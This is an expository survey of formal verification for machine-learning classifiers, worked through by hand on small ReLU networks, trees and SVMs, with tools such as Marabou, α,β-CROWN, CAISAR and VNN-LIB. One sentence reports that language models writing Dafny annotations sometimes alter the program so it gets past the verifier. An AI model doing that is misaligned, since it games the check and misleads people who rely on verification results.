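# Deductive verification of machine-learning classifiers: proof obligations, specifications and the limits of proof

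## Program proofs and learned classifiers: the basic ideas

Deductive verification is a method for proving that a computer program does what it should. A person writes a specification, which states in logic what the program must achieve. A tool then turns the program and its specification into a set of formulas. If all the formulas are true, the program meets its specification. Computer scientists devised the method in the 1960s for programs that people write by hand. Over roughly the last ten years, researchers have extended it to classifiers learned from data. A classifier is a function that gives an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "dog" or "zebra" for a photograph. A trained classifier is also a program with a simple structure, but stating what it should do is much harder, for reasons given in a later section.

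### A triple and its proof

Take a program of three lines, where the sign := stores the value on its right in the variable on its left.

```
more := x + y
less := x − y
gap  := more − less
```

Suppose the programmer wants gap to be positive at the end. With x = 5 and y = −1 the program computes more = 4, less = 6 and gap = −2, so the requirement fails. It holds whenever y is positive, and a Hoare triple is the standard way to write that down:

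```
{ y > 0 }  more := x + y; less := x − y; gap := more − less  { gap > 0 }
```

The general form is {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. This triple means that if C starts in any state where P is true, and if C finishes, then Q is true when it finishes. It doesn't cover starting states where P is false. The first two lines above come from the tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In the tutorial, the postcondition is less < x < more, and Dafny rejects the program until the programmer adds the precondition 0 < y.

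The proof works backwards from the postcondition and needs only the assignment rule. For a statement to be true of a variable after an assignment, it must be true of the assigned expression beforehand. Each step therefore replaces a variable with the right-hand side of its assignment.

```
after line 3:    gap > 0
before line 3:   more − less > 0
before line 2:   more − (x − y) > 0
before line 1:   (x + y) − (x − y) > 0,  that is,  y > 0
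```

The last line is the weakest precondition, the least we must assume for the postcondition to hold after the program runs. A stronger assumption, such as y > 10, would also be enough. To prove a triple, it is enough to show that its precondition implies the weakest precondition. This implication is a proof obligation, often called a "verification condition". Here the obligation is a statement of pure arithmetic that no longer mentions the program, "for all x and y, if y > 0 then (x + y) − (x − y) > 0".

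Proofs about programs are older than this notation. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces them to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made the method systematic for flowcharts. Floyd attached a proposition to each arrow and gave, for each type of command, a condition guaranteeing that if control enters by an arrow whose proposition is true, it leaves by one whose proposition is true. Induction on the number of executed commands then extends this guarantee to the whole program. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, turned the idea into axioms and rules of inference for program text, including the assignment rule. Hoare put the braces around the program, writing P{Q}R, and later authors moved them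 to the conditions.

Dijkstra (1975) introduced the weakest precondition in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. He wrote wp(S, R) for the weakest precondition of a program S and a postcondition R, and gave a rule for each construct of a small language. The rule for two commands in a row is wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)), which is the backward pass shown above. Dijkstra's definition also requires the program to stop, whereas a Hoare triple is true of a program that runs forever.

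### Discharging the obligations

A modern tool calculates the obligations itself and passes them to other software for proof, usually an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. The solver looks for values that make a formula true under the fixed rules of theories such as integer or real arithmetic. To prove an obligation, the tool gives its negation to the solver. For the triple above, the solver looks for x and y with y > 0 and (x + y) − (x − y) ≤ 0. No such values exist, so the obligation is valid and the solver has discharged it. Without the precondition, the solver would return a value such as y = 0, giving the programmer an input on which the program fails. The solver may also run out of time or give up on a formula that is too hard for it, which leaves the question open.

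The alternative is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs people write. Urban and Miné (2021) write in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that a proof assistant offers a far more expressive logic and checks every proof with a small trusted core, but depends on the user's ingenuity and can take a lot of time. Many projects use both approaches. In one aviation use that Urban and Miné describe, engineers proved properties of individual C functions, and the SMT solver discharged 95% of the obligations automatically, while the rest needed human interaction.

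Loops make proofs hard to automate because the number of passes can depend on the input, so the backward calculation has no fixed place to end. An example is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, for n ≥ 0.

```
i := 0; s := 0
while i < n do
    i := i + 1; s := s + i
```

The postcondition is s = n(n + 1)/2. To prove it one needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. Here "s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n" will do. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses a summation of this sort to show what Dafny must then prove:

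- The invariant holds at the start. With i = 0 and s = 0 it reads 0 = 0 and 0 ≤ n.
- One pass preserves it. If s = i(i + 1)/2 and i < n, then s + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2 and i + 1 ≤ n.
- At the exit it yields the postcondition. The loop stops when i < n is false; together with i ≤ n this gives i = n, and so s = n(n + 1)/2.

The proof needs the clause i ≤ n. Without it, we know only that i is at least n when the loop ends, and the last step fails. With i < n in its place, the second obligation fails on the final pass. Finding a statement that remains true through every pass and is strong enough at the end takes thought. Dijkstra spoke of it as "invention", in contrast to the routine calculation that suffices for a program without loops. Floyd had already foreseen in 1967 that the programmer would annotate the entrances and one point in each innermost loop, and that a machine would do the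 rest.

Dafny still leaves the invariants to its user, but language models can now write them. *DafnyPro* (2026) has language models write the annotations and revises them using the verifier's feedback. *AxDafny* (2026) has models write the program as well, and *Learning from Mutants* (2026) trains small models specifically for loop invariants. A wrong invariant does not make a proof invalid, because the verifier checks it and rejects it. However, *DafnyPro* reports that models sometimes change the program itself to get it through the verifier, so it discards any output that changes the original code.

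### What a classifier computes

The classifiers in most of this literature are neural networks. A network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant, and then usually applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed. The last layer omits the ReLU and produces one score per label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

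A network small enough to print appears in a lecture course, Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*. In simpler notation, with inputs a and b and scores u and v, it is this program:

```
h1 := max(0, a + b + 4)
h2 := max(0, 0.5a + 0.5b + 3)
g1 := max(0, 2·h1 + 3·h2)
g2 := max(0, h1 − h2)
u  := g1 − g2 − 14
v  := 0.5·g1 − 1.5·g2 − 8
```

For a = 0.5 and b = 0.75, the first layer gives 5.25 and 3.625, and the second gives 21.375 and 1.625. The scores are u = 5.75 and v = 0.25, so the network chooses the first label. Many networks add a final step, the softmax function, that converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes the label.

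Practical classifiers have the same form, with thousands or millions of weights. The program contains no loops, so nobody has to invent a loop invariant to verify it. Albarghouthi explains that an ordinary network is a graph without cycles, and that even a recurrent network, which is used for text and other sequences and drawn with a loop, unrolls into such a graph once the input length is known. The difficulty is instead the number of cases, because every ReLU is a choice between two branches and a network with a thousand ReLUs has up to 2^1000 combinations.

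### Testing and proof

People normally judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct labels on a set of examples not used in training. If new inputs resemble those examples, test accuracy helps estimate how often the classifier will label them correctly, but it doesn't establish whether any particular new input will be labeled correctly. Hoare described the same habit among programmers in 1969, who tried a program on a reasonable variety of cases and then believed that it would always work.

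A proof covers every input that meets the precondition. Albarghouthi's standard example concerns an image c of a handwritten digit, made up of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. The precondition admits every image x in which each pixel differs from its counterpart in c by at most 0.1, and the postcondition requires the network f to give x and c the same label:

```
{ |x − c| ≤ 0.1 }  r1 := f(x); r2 := f(c)  { class(r1) = class(r2) }
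```

Here "class" means the label with the highest score. The property is an instance of local robustness, which means that the label stays the same for every input within a given distance of one chosen input. If pixel values are real numbers, infinitely many images satisfy the precondition. Even if each pixel can take only 256 levels, as in an ordinary image file, more than 10^1100 images satisfy it, so testing could not cover them all.

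A proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition, but it establishes only the postcondition, which may not require the network's answers to be correct. The triple above would hold even if the network read c, and every image near it, as the wrong digit. Testing can catch this error because testers compare the network's answers with labels that people supplied. Ordinary programs have the same problem on a smaller scale. Dafny's tutorial specifies an absolute-value routine by the postcondition that the result is not negative, then shows that a routine that always returns 0 also passes. A stronger postcondition easily fixes this by defining the absolute value completely, but no one has a comparable formula for "this image shows a 7".

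### Sound and complete tools

A verifier is a tool that tries to prove a property of a given network or find a counterexample. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but makes the postcondition false. For the digit, this would be an image within 0.1 of c that receives a different label. One counterexample refutes the property, and anyone can check it by running the network.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles, given enough time. Neither implies the other, since a tool that never reports a property as proved is sound but useless, and one that reports every property as proved is complete but misleading. Soundness is essential, but it often holds only under certain conditions. Urban and Miné note that a tool may be sound only for part of a programming language, or only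 for an idealised version of it in which numbers are exact reals rather than the rounded numbers computers use. They ask for such limits to be stated openly.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is correct. Tool builders therefore have to give up full automation, restrict the programs they handle, or accept that the tool will sometimes fail on a correct program. Networks of weighted sums and ReLUs are one such restricted class. Complete verifiers exist for them, though these can take a very long time to reach an answer.

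### Two uses of the term

In the narrow sense, "deductive verification" means proving annotated programs correct. A person or a language model writes the program with its preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and a tool derives the proof obligations from the text. Dafny and Why3 both work this way. According to its *Foreword*, Why3 relies on external provers, "both automated and interactive", to discharge the obligations. For a classifier, this approach suits the code around the network, or a general theorem about networks of a given type.

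The term can also cover a second activity, in which a tool compiles a fixed network and one property into a single formula for a solver. The formula contains the precondition, the negation of the postcondition, and an equation for every unit. If no values satisfy the formula, the property is true. This method needs no annotations, but its result holds for only one set of weights, so the process must be repeated if the network is retrained. The logic is the same as for the three-line program, and both uses of the term appear below.

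Abstract interpretation, the main alternative to using a solver to search for a bad output, computes a set that is certain to contain every possible output and checks whether the whole set is acceptable. The method is fast and sound, but the set is usually too large, so it may contain bad outputs that the network can never produce.

Urban's small network shows how that happens. When a and b each range from 0 to 1, an analysis that carries only the lowest and highest possible value of each unit from layer to layer puts u between 0 and 10 and v between −4 and 4. These ranges overlap, so the analysis cannot rule out that the second label sometimes wins. The actual ranges are 2 to 8 for u and −1 to 1 for v, so the first label always wins. The computed ranges are too wide because the analysis treats h1 and h2 as if they varied independently, although both rise and fall with a + b. When Urban's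 analysis records each unit as both an interval and a formula in the inputs, it finds the exact ranges and the proof succeeds.

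## How a specification and a trained classifier become proof obligations

### A network small enough to prove by hand

A network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two labels is enough to show the whole method. The inputs are x1 and x2, and the labels A and B each have a score.

```
h1 := max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.7)
h2 := max(0, x1 − x2)
A  := h2
B  := h1
```

At the input (0.6, 0.2) the network computes h1 = 0.1 and h2 = 0.4, so it chooses label A. The margin, which is the score of A minus the score of B, is 0.3. Suppose the specification is local robustness at this point, which means the network must choose A whenever each input moves by at most 0.1.

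```
{ 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.7 and 0.1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.3 }  network  { A > B }
```

The postcondition moves back through the layers just as it did through the three-line program.

```
after the network:      A > B
before the last layer:  h2 > h1
before the ReLUs:       max(0, x1 − x2) > max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.7)
```

The last line is the weakest precondition, and the proof obligation is that every point of the box satisfies it. For this network, the condition simplifies to x1 > x2 and x2 < 0.35, because one ReLU exceeds another only if its argument is positive and larger than the other's. In the box, x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is at most 0.3, so the property is true.

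The same formula gives the exact limit. x2 starts at 0.2 and can rise by any amount below 0.15 without changing the label. At a distance of 0.15, the box contains (0.6, 0.35), where both scores are 0.25. At a distance of 0.2, it contains (0.6, 0.4), where A = 0.2 and B = 0.3, so the network outputs B and this input is a counterexample.

A solver can't rely on finding such a simplification, so it negates the obligation and searches the box for a point with A ≤ B. Each ReLU is either active and passes its argument on unchanged, or inactive and returns zero. Once we fix the states of both ReLUs, only linear inequalities remain.

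| h1 | h2 | A counterexample needs | In the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 − x2 ≤ x1 + x2 − 0.7, so x2 ≥ 0.35 | x2 ≤ 0.3 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0.2 |
| either | inactive | x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0.2 |

Every case ends in a contradiction, which proves the property. When both ReLUs are active, the margin is 0.7 − 2·x2, which falls to 0.1 at x2 = 0.3. When h1 is inactive, the margin never drops below 0.3. The smallest margin in the box is therefore 0.1.

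Interval bounds are too loose to prove this, as they were for Urban's network. They put h2 between 0.2 and 0.6 and h1 between 0 and 0.3, so they guarantee only a margin of at least 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The calculation combines the lowest score for A, which occurs at (0.5, 0.3), with the highest score for B, which occurs at (0.7, 0.3), although no single input produces both.

### The general form of the obligation

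Substitution works badly on larger networks. Each unit reads every unit of the layer before it, so the formula multiplies in length at each step back. Verifiers avoid this by keeping a variable for every unit and stating its value in a separate equation. Albarghouthi gives the obligation in this general form:

```
(precondition and network equations) implies postcondition
```

In the example, the precondition is the box, the network equations are the four lines of the program read as equalities, and the postcondition is A > B. The formula's length grows only in proportion to the number of units and connections. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) proves by induction over the layers that the equations hold exactly when every variable has the value the network computes for its unit. The formula is therefore valid if and only if the network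 has the property.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, states its problems in the negated form, so SAT ("satisfiable") means that a counterexample exists and UNSAT means that the property holds (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*).

The equivalence requires the solver's logic to express each unit exactly. Linear real arithmetic can express weighted sums and ReLUs, but not the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that some networks use in place of the ReLU. Albarghouthi encloses the sigmoid's curve in a staircase of boxes. For arguments between 0 and 1, for example, the formula allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. Proofs remain valid because the looser formula includes everything the network can do, but it also includes things the network can't do, which can produce false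 counterexamples.

The classifier has no loops, so the proof needs no invariant. The work is in checking the ReLU cases, and only undecided ReLUs add cases. A ReLU is undecided if its argument is positive for some inputs that satisfy the precondition and negative for others, and n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases. In the example, h2 is active throughout the box and only h1 is undecided, so two cases are enough. The general problem is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Practical tools differ in how they avoid checking most of the cases.

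### Putting off the cases: Reluplex and Marabou

Linear inequalities alone are comparatively easy to solve. The simplex method gives each variable a trial value and repairs one violated bound at a time. It stops when all the bounds hold, or when it reaches one that no permitted change can repair. A general SMT solver treats each ReLU as an "or" between two linear cases, and it may call simplex once for every combination of cases.

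*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex algorithm to handle ReLUs directly. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. To correct a mismatch, it changes one of the two variables and then repairs any bounds this breaks. It splits a ReLU into cases only after repeated repairs have failed.

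The example with a distance of 0.2 shows the idea without the bookkeeping of simplex. The solver searches for a point with h2 ≤ h1, where x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x2 between 0 and 0.4. The arguments of the two ReLUs are b1 and b2.

1. At (0.6, 0.2), b1 = h1 = 0.1 and b2 = h2 = 0.4. The requirement h2 ≤ h1 fails, so the solver raises h1 to 0.4.
2. Now h1 disagrees with b1, so the solver raises b1 to 0.4 as well. This requires x1 + x2 = 1.1.
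3. Raising x2 alone would take it to 0.5, beyond its bound. The solver sets x2 to 0.4 and x1 to 0.7.
4. With these inputs b2 is 0.3, so the solver lowers h2 to 0.3. Every constraint now holds.

The input (0.7, 0.4) is a genuine counterexample, with A = 0.3 and B = 0.4, and the solver found it without splitting either ReLU.

At a distance of 0.1, bounds are enough to rule out a counterexample. The argument of h2 is at least 0.2, so h2 is active and at least 0.2. A counterexample needs h1 ≥ h2, so h1 must be positive and therefore active. With both ReLUs active, a counterexample needs x2 ≥ 0.35, which contradicts the precondition. This proof needs no split either. Katz and colleagues tighten bounds in this way throughout the search, and use contradictions to undo several earlier splits at once when only one of them caused the contradiction.

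Katz et al. tested the Reluplex algorithm on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. The implementation split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases after repairing it five times, and once about 10% of the ReLUs had been split, bound tightening often settled the rest. For one property, the search completed proofs on 41 of the networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, whereas full enumeration would require up to 2^300 cases per network. The search timed out on the other four, so postponing splits doesn't always avoid them.

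Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that replaces the Reluplex procedure with one called DeepSoI. DeepSoI adds up the amounts by which the trial values violate the ReLU equations and tries to reduce the total to zero, which would give a counterexample. If it has to split, it chooses the ReLU whose split seems to affect this total most. Marabou also recalculates bounds through the whole network each time the search reaches a new state, which makes it similar to the family of methods described next.

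### Bounding first, then branching

Branch-and-bound first computes a quick lower bound on the margin, accepts the property if the bound is positive, and divides the problem only if it isn't. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls it the state-of-the-art approach and reports that both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors, use it.

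The bounds usually come from replacing each undecided ReLU with straight lines. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the standard construction. If the argument z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the output lies below the line that joins (l, 0) to (u, u), and above a line αz, where the tool may choose any α from 0 to 1. In the example z = x1 + x2 − 0.7 ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so the upper line is

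```
h1 ≤ 0.75·z + 0.075
```

Only the upper line matters here, because a large h1 is what hurts label A. Substituting it into the margin gives

```
A − B ≥ (x1 − x2) − 0.75·(x1 + x2 − 0.7) − 0.075
      = 0.25·x1 − 1.75·x2 + 0.45
```

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.3, where it equals 0.05. Linear bounds therefore directly prove the property, which intervals failed to do. They track which inputs each score depends on, so they do not combine scores from different points. The three calculations compare as follows for a distance ε, where the formula for linear bounds applies from ε = 0.05, the point at which h1 first becomes undecided.

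| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At ε = 0.1 | Proves the property for |
|---|---|---|---|
| intervals | 0.3 − 4ε | −0.1 | ε < 0.075 |
| linear bounds | 0.35 − 3ε | 0.05 | ε < 0.117 (rounded) |
| all cases | 0.3 − 2ε | 0.1 | ε < 0.15 |

At ε = 0.12 the linear bound is −0.01, so the tool has to branch on whether h1 is active. If h1 is active, the margin is 0.7 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.06. If h1 is inactive, the margin is x1 − x2, which is at least 0.16. Both margins are positive, so both branches are safe. With many ReLUs, these choices form a tree. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes how bounds prune this tree. Once a branch has fixed some ReLUs, tighter bounds often fix others, and the tool abandons a branch as soon as its bounds rule out a counterexample.

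Branching on h1 also adds information that the bound above didn't use. In the inactive branch x1 + x2 − 0.7 ≤ 0. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains how β-CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN's treatment of splits, exploits this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since the added term is never positive in this branch, the following inequality holds there for every such β:

```
x1 − x2  ≥  x1 − x2 + β·(x1 + x2 − 0.7)
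```

With β = 0, the smallest value of the right-hand side over the box is 0.16. With β = 1, the right-hand side becomes 2·x1 − 0.7, which is at least 0.26, the exact minimum in this branch. The tool searches for a β that gives a tight bound, and any value it tries gives a sound one.

The tool can also divide the input box. At ε = 0.1, cutting the range of x1 into three equal parts lets even interval bounds prove the property, with a margin of at least 0.03 in each part. The number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so this works well with two inputs but poorly with 784 pixels. When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, by default it splits the input ranges only for networks with at most ten inputs.

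A mixed-integer solver reaches the same relaxation by another route. It gives each undecided ReLU a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For h1 the constraints are

```
h1 ≥ 0,   h1 ≥ z,   h1 ≤ 0.3·d,   h1 ≤ z + 0.1·(1 − d)
```

Setting d = 1 forces h1 = z, and setting d = 0 forces h1 = 0. If the solver lets d take any value between 0 and 1, the largest possible h1 is 0.75·z + 0.075, which is the upper line above. The solver then branches on d.

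### Decision trees and support vector machines

Nothing in the general form is special to neural networks. A decision tree asks a series of questions about the inputs and returns the value at the leaf it reaches. Take a tree that returns 1 for label A and −1 for label B:

```
v = if x2 < 0.35 then (if x1 < 0.3 then −1 else 1) else −1
```

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) turns each leaf into a formula that contains the tests on the path to it and the value it returns, and joins these formulas with "or".

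```
(x2 < 0.35 and x1 < 0.3 and v = −1)
or (x2 < 0.35 and x1 ≥ 0.3 and v = 1)
or (x2 ≥ 0.35 and v = −1)
```

Any input satisfies the tests of exactly one leaf. Within 0.1 of (0.6, 0.2), only the middle line is possible, so the tree always chooses A. Within 0.2, the last line is also possible, and (0.6, 0.4) is again a counterexample. A single tree is easy to verify because the tool can compare each leaf with the precondition. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

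An ensemble adds up the values of many trees, and the proof obligation is that this sum is positive. The trees share their inputs, so they may not all reach their lowest values at once. Suppose one tree returns 1 if x1 < 0.6 and −0.5 otherwise, while another returns −0.5 if x1 < 0.6 and 1 otherwise. Their sum is 0.5 everywhere, but adding the lowest value of each tree gives −1. Interval bounds on a network are loose for the same reason. An exact method has to consider which leaves one input can reach together. Chen and colleagues treat this as a search in a graph whose nodes are leaves and whose links join compatible leaves from different trees. The problem is NP-complete for ensembles, as it is for ReLU networks.

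*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) applies such an encoding to a model that predicts whether the ground will move sideways in an earthquake. It writes each tree as a nested "if" term, like the one above, and the ensemble as a sum of those terms. The model's 100 trees have 2,380 leaves, out of a possible 3,200 at depth five. The encoding also rounds thresholds and leaf values to 32-bit numbers to match the arithmetic of XGBoost, the library that trained the trees. Urban and Miné note that mixed-integer encodings also grow only linearly with the size of the ensemble, but can take too long to solve when there are many trees or inputs.

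A linear support vector machine, or SVM, is simpler still. Training selects some of the examples, called support vectors, and gives each a coefficient. To classify an input, the SVM multiplies it by each support vector, weights the results by the coefficients, and adds a constant. In the linear case this collapses into one weighted sum, such as

```
s = x1 − 2·x2 + 0.2
```

with label A if s is positive. At (0.6, 0.2) the score is 0.4. Moving each input by up to ε can lower s by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3ε. The lowest score is 0.4 − 3ε, or 0.1 at ε = 0.1, and one line of arithmetic discharges the obligation.

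The proof needs cases again when there are more than two labels. A common scheme trains one SVM for each pair of labels and chooses the label that wins the most comparisons. Ten labels need 45 comparisons, and the result of each may differ between inputs that satisfy the precondition.

### One specification through CAISAR

CAISAR connects these encodings to deductive verification in the narrow sense. It is an open-source platform built on Why3, which Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, extended so that a specification can refer to a trained model. The user writes in WhyML, the language of Why3. The running example takes this form:

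```
goal stays_A:
  let nn = Model.read_model "two_inputs.onnx" in
  forall x. Vector.has_length x 2 ->
    0.5 .<= x[0] .<= 0.7 ->
    0.1 .<= x[1] .<= 0.3 ->
    let y = nn @@ x in
    y[1] .< y[0]
```

The file is in ONNX, a standard format for trained networks, and the operator @@ applies a model to an input. CAISAR first evaluates whatever it can. It loads the model and, since x is known to have length 2, replaces the vector with two variables. If a specification ranges over a dataset, CAISAR expands it into conditions on the individual examples. Why3's machinery then simplifies the resulting goals and translates each one for the user's chosen prover.

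Many neural-network verifiers read VNN-LIB, a query language that VNN-COMP adopted in 2021. For them the goal becomes a search for a counterexample.

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.5))  (assert (<= X_0 0.7))
(assert (>= X_1 0.1))  (assert (<= X_1 0.3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

The verifier receives these lines with the ONNX file. If it returns UNSAT, Why3 records the goal as proved. CAISAR supports nine provers, including Marabou, α,β-CROWN and general SMT solvers such as Z3, so a user can check the same specification with several of them.

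The translation is less direct when the specification contains a calculation. Suppose a sensor reports x1 and x2 as percentages, while the network expects fractions. The natural precondition is that the first reading lies between 50 and 70, and the specification applies the network to the readings divided by 100. The original VNN-LIB cannot express that division. CAISAR therefore adds a node to the network's graph that divides the inputs by 100, and removes the division from the formula. The verifier then receives a slightly larger network and a simple box of inputs.

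Alberti and colleagues tested this on ten ACAS Xu properties. The networks take rescaled inputs, but the engineers' requirements are in physical units such as feet, which is an instance of the embedding gap. After editing, one property says that if the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and slow, and the aircraft is fast, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. The verifier PyRAT answered six of the ten original queries but only two of the edited ones within the time limit, because the added nodes handle one number at a time and verifiers work best on whole arrays. Marabou's Python interface did worse and reported counterexamples to three properties that are true. Editing preserves a query's meaning but can produce a query that existing tools handle badly.

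CAISAR processes SVMs the same way, by rewriting them as graphs. On ten robustness queries about handwritten digits, its answers agreed with those of SAVer, a dedicated SVM verifier. SAVer took about 45 milliseconds per query, and CAISAR with PyRAT took about 20 seconds.

### Properties of two runs or two networks

Some requirements compare the network's outputs on two inputs. For the example, one might require that raising x2 never increases A's lead over B. A counterexample consists of two inputs, so the obligation includes the network equations twice, with separate variables for each run. Xie and colleagues use the same construction for different networks, joining their equations with "and".

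A tool that accepts only one network needs a combined one. Write the larger value of x2 as x2 + t, with t ≥ 0. The combined network has three inputs, x1, x2 and t, and contains two copies of the original. One copy reads x1 and x2, and the other reads x1 and x2 + t, with the addition as part of the graph. The two outputs are A's leads in the two runs:

```
m  = max(0, x1 − x2)     − max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.7)
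m' = max(0, x1 − x2 − t) − max(0, x1 + x2 + t − 0.7)
```

The property is now m' ≤ m for every t ≥ 0, an ordinary statement about one network. This holds because increasing t can only lower the first term of m' and raise the term subtracted from it. But the number of ReLUs has doubled, and a tool that bounds the two copies separately ignores how their values are related.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) keeps that connection by adding variables for the differences between corresponding units, and it can split on those variables too. In the example, whichever ReLUs are active, h1 rises and h2 falls by between 0 and t from the first run to the second. These bounds prove the property without splitting into cases.

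Another comparison of this kind checks whether two networks are equivalent, which is useful when an engineer replaces a network with a smaller one. Xie and colleagues asked whether pairs of independently trained networks agreed to within a small error on every possible input. Their verifier, a modified version of Marabou, found a disagreement in every pair. They hadn't trained the networks to agree, and the precondition allowed any input, so the result is weak evidence of disagreement on realistic images. When Alberti and colleagues gave CAISAR an equivalence query about two networks with five inputs, every prover timed out.

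### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 required combined networks because each query could refer to only one network, with one input array and one output array. Merging the files takes extra work. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) also point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the solver then checks a file that nobody deploys, and can't detect that two parts of it are copies, so it can't share bounds between them.

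They list other faults in the old version. It had no formal grammar, so solvers implemented incompatible variants. It gave users no way to specify whether numbers were exact reals or 32-bit approximations. It also had no formal semantics to define precisely which mathematical problem a query represents. Without that definition, nobody can prove that a solver solves the right problem, or that a tool such as CAISAR translates a specification correctly.

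Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks. After a line giving the version, the comparison of two runs reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [2]))
(assert (== X[0] V[0]))
(assert (<= X[1] V[1]))
(assert (< (- Y[0] Y[1]) (- W[0] W[1])))
```

Given this query, the solver looks for two inputs with the same x1, where the second has at least as large an x2 and gives A a larger lead. The phrase "equal-to" means that f and g are the same model. The related declaration "isomorphic-to" is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can also refer to several input and output arrays and to values inside the network.

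Each variable has a type. The type "real" in this query lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, so the answer may not hold for the running program, which uses rounded arithmetic. With a type such as "float32", the query is about the rounded values themselves.

The semantics of VNN-LIB were difficult to define because a query depends on an ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues solve this with a "network theory", which lists what any model format must supply, including number types, arithmetic and the function each model computes. They define VNN-LIB in terms of this list, so a new release of ONNX requires a new description of ONNX but no change to the query language. They also formalise the grammar, types and semantics in the proof assistant Agda, which checks that the definitions fit together. Later proofs about solvers and translators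 can build on this formalisation, but it doesn't verify any existing solver, and the meaning of an actual ONNX file must still be defined separately.

Solvers have begun to adopt the new version. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), every benchmark in the regular track came with a 2.0 specification. The solvers handled most of these and fell back on the 1.0 version when a specification used a construct they didn't support. The organisers aim to move fully to 2.0 in 2027.

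## Why correct classification is hard to specify, and which properties can be stated

### Why nobody can write the formula

A verifier can prove a property only if somebody has written it as a formula. For a network that classifies road signs, the obvious postcondition is that it outputs "stop sign" exactly when the image shows a stop sign. Stating this formally requires a formula over pixel values that is true of every image of a stop sign and false of every other image. Anyone who had such a formula could evaluate it on new images, so the formula would itself be a classifier. People train networks for this task because nobody knows such a formula.

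In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) raised the problem for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. They called such a specification "hard, perhaps even impossible" to write when a machine has to match human performance, as in the Turing test. They proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead (discussed in a later section). *VERIFAI* (2019) extends the judgement to every component that imitates human perception, including those that converse in natural language. Albarghouthi says that Turing could prove a factorial routine correct because mathematics defines the factorial, but that nobody can mathematically define what it means to recognise a cat or translate English into Hindi, which is the whole point of using deep learning for such tasks.

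None of this is a proof of impossibility, and one step of the argument is too quick. A specification can be far easier to write than a program that meets it. The equation A × B = C specifies factoring without any hint of how to find A and B. Something similar is conceivable for images. A graphics simulator R turns the description of a scene into a picture, so one could write:

```
x shows a stop sign  if and only if
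there is a scene s that contains a stop sign, with R(s) = x
```

This defines the label but gives no practical way to compute it, since a classifier built from it would have to search through all possible scenes. *CAMUS*, by Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, proposes simulators as a source of specifications for perception. The weak point is the simulator, because if no simulated scene reproduces a photograph exactly, the formula labels the photograph as showing no stop sign, even if it shows one. The argument therefore still holds in an amended form: nobody has a formula for the label that is accurate on real photographs, even one too slow to run.

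The argument is weaker for other tasks. In the collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues verified, engineers trained a network to replace a much larger table of rules, and that table is a complete specification. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, makes the same point about networks that learn to sort a list, where the ordinary specification of sorting applies.

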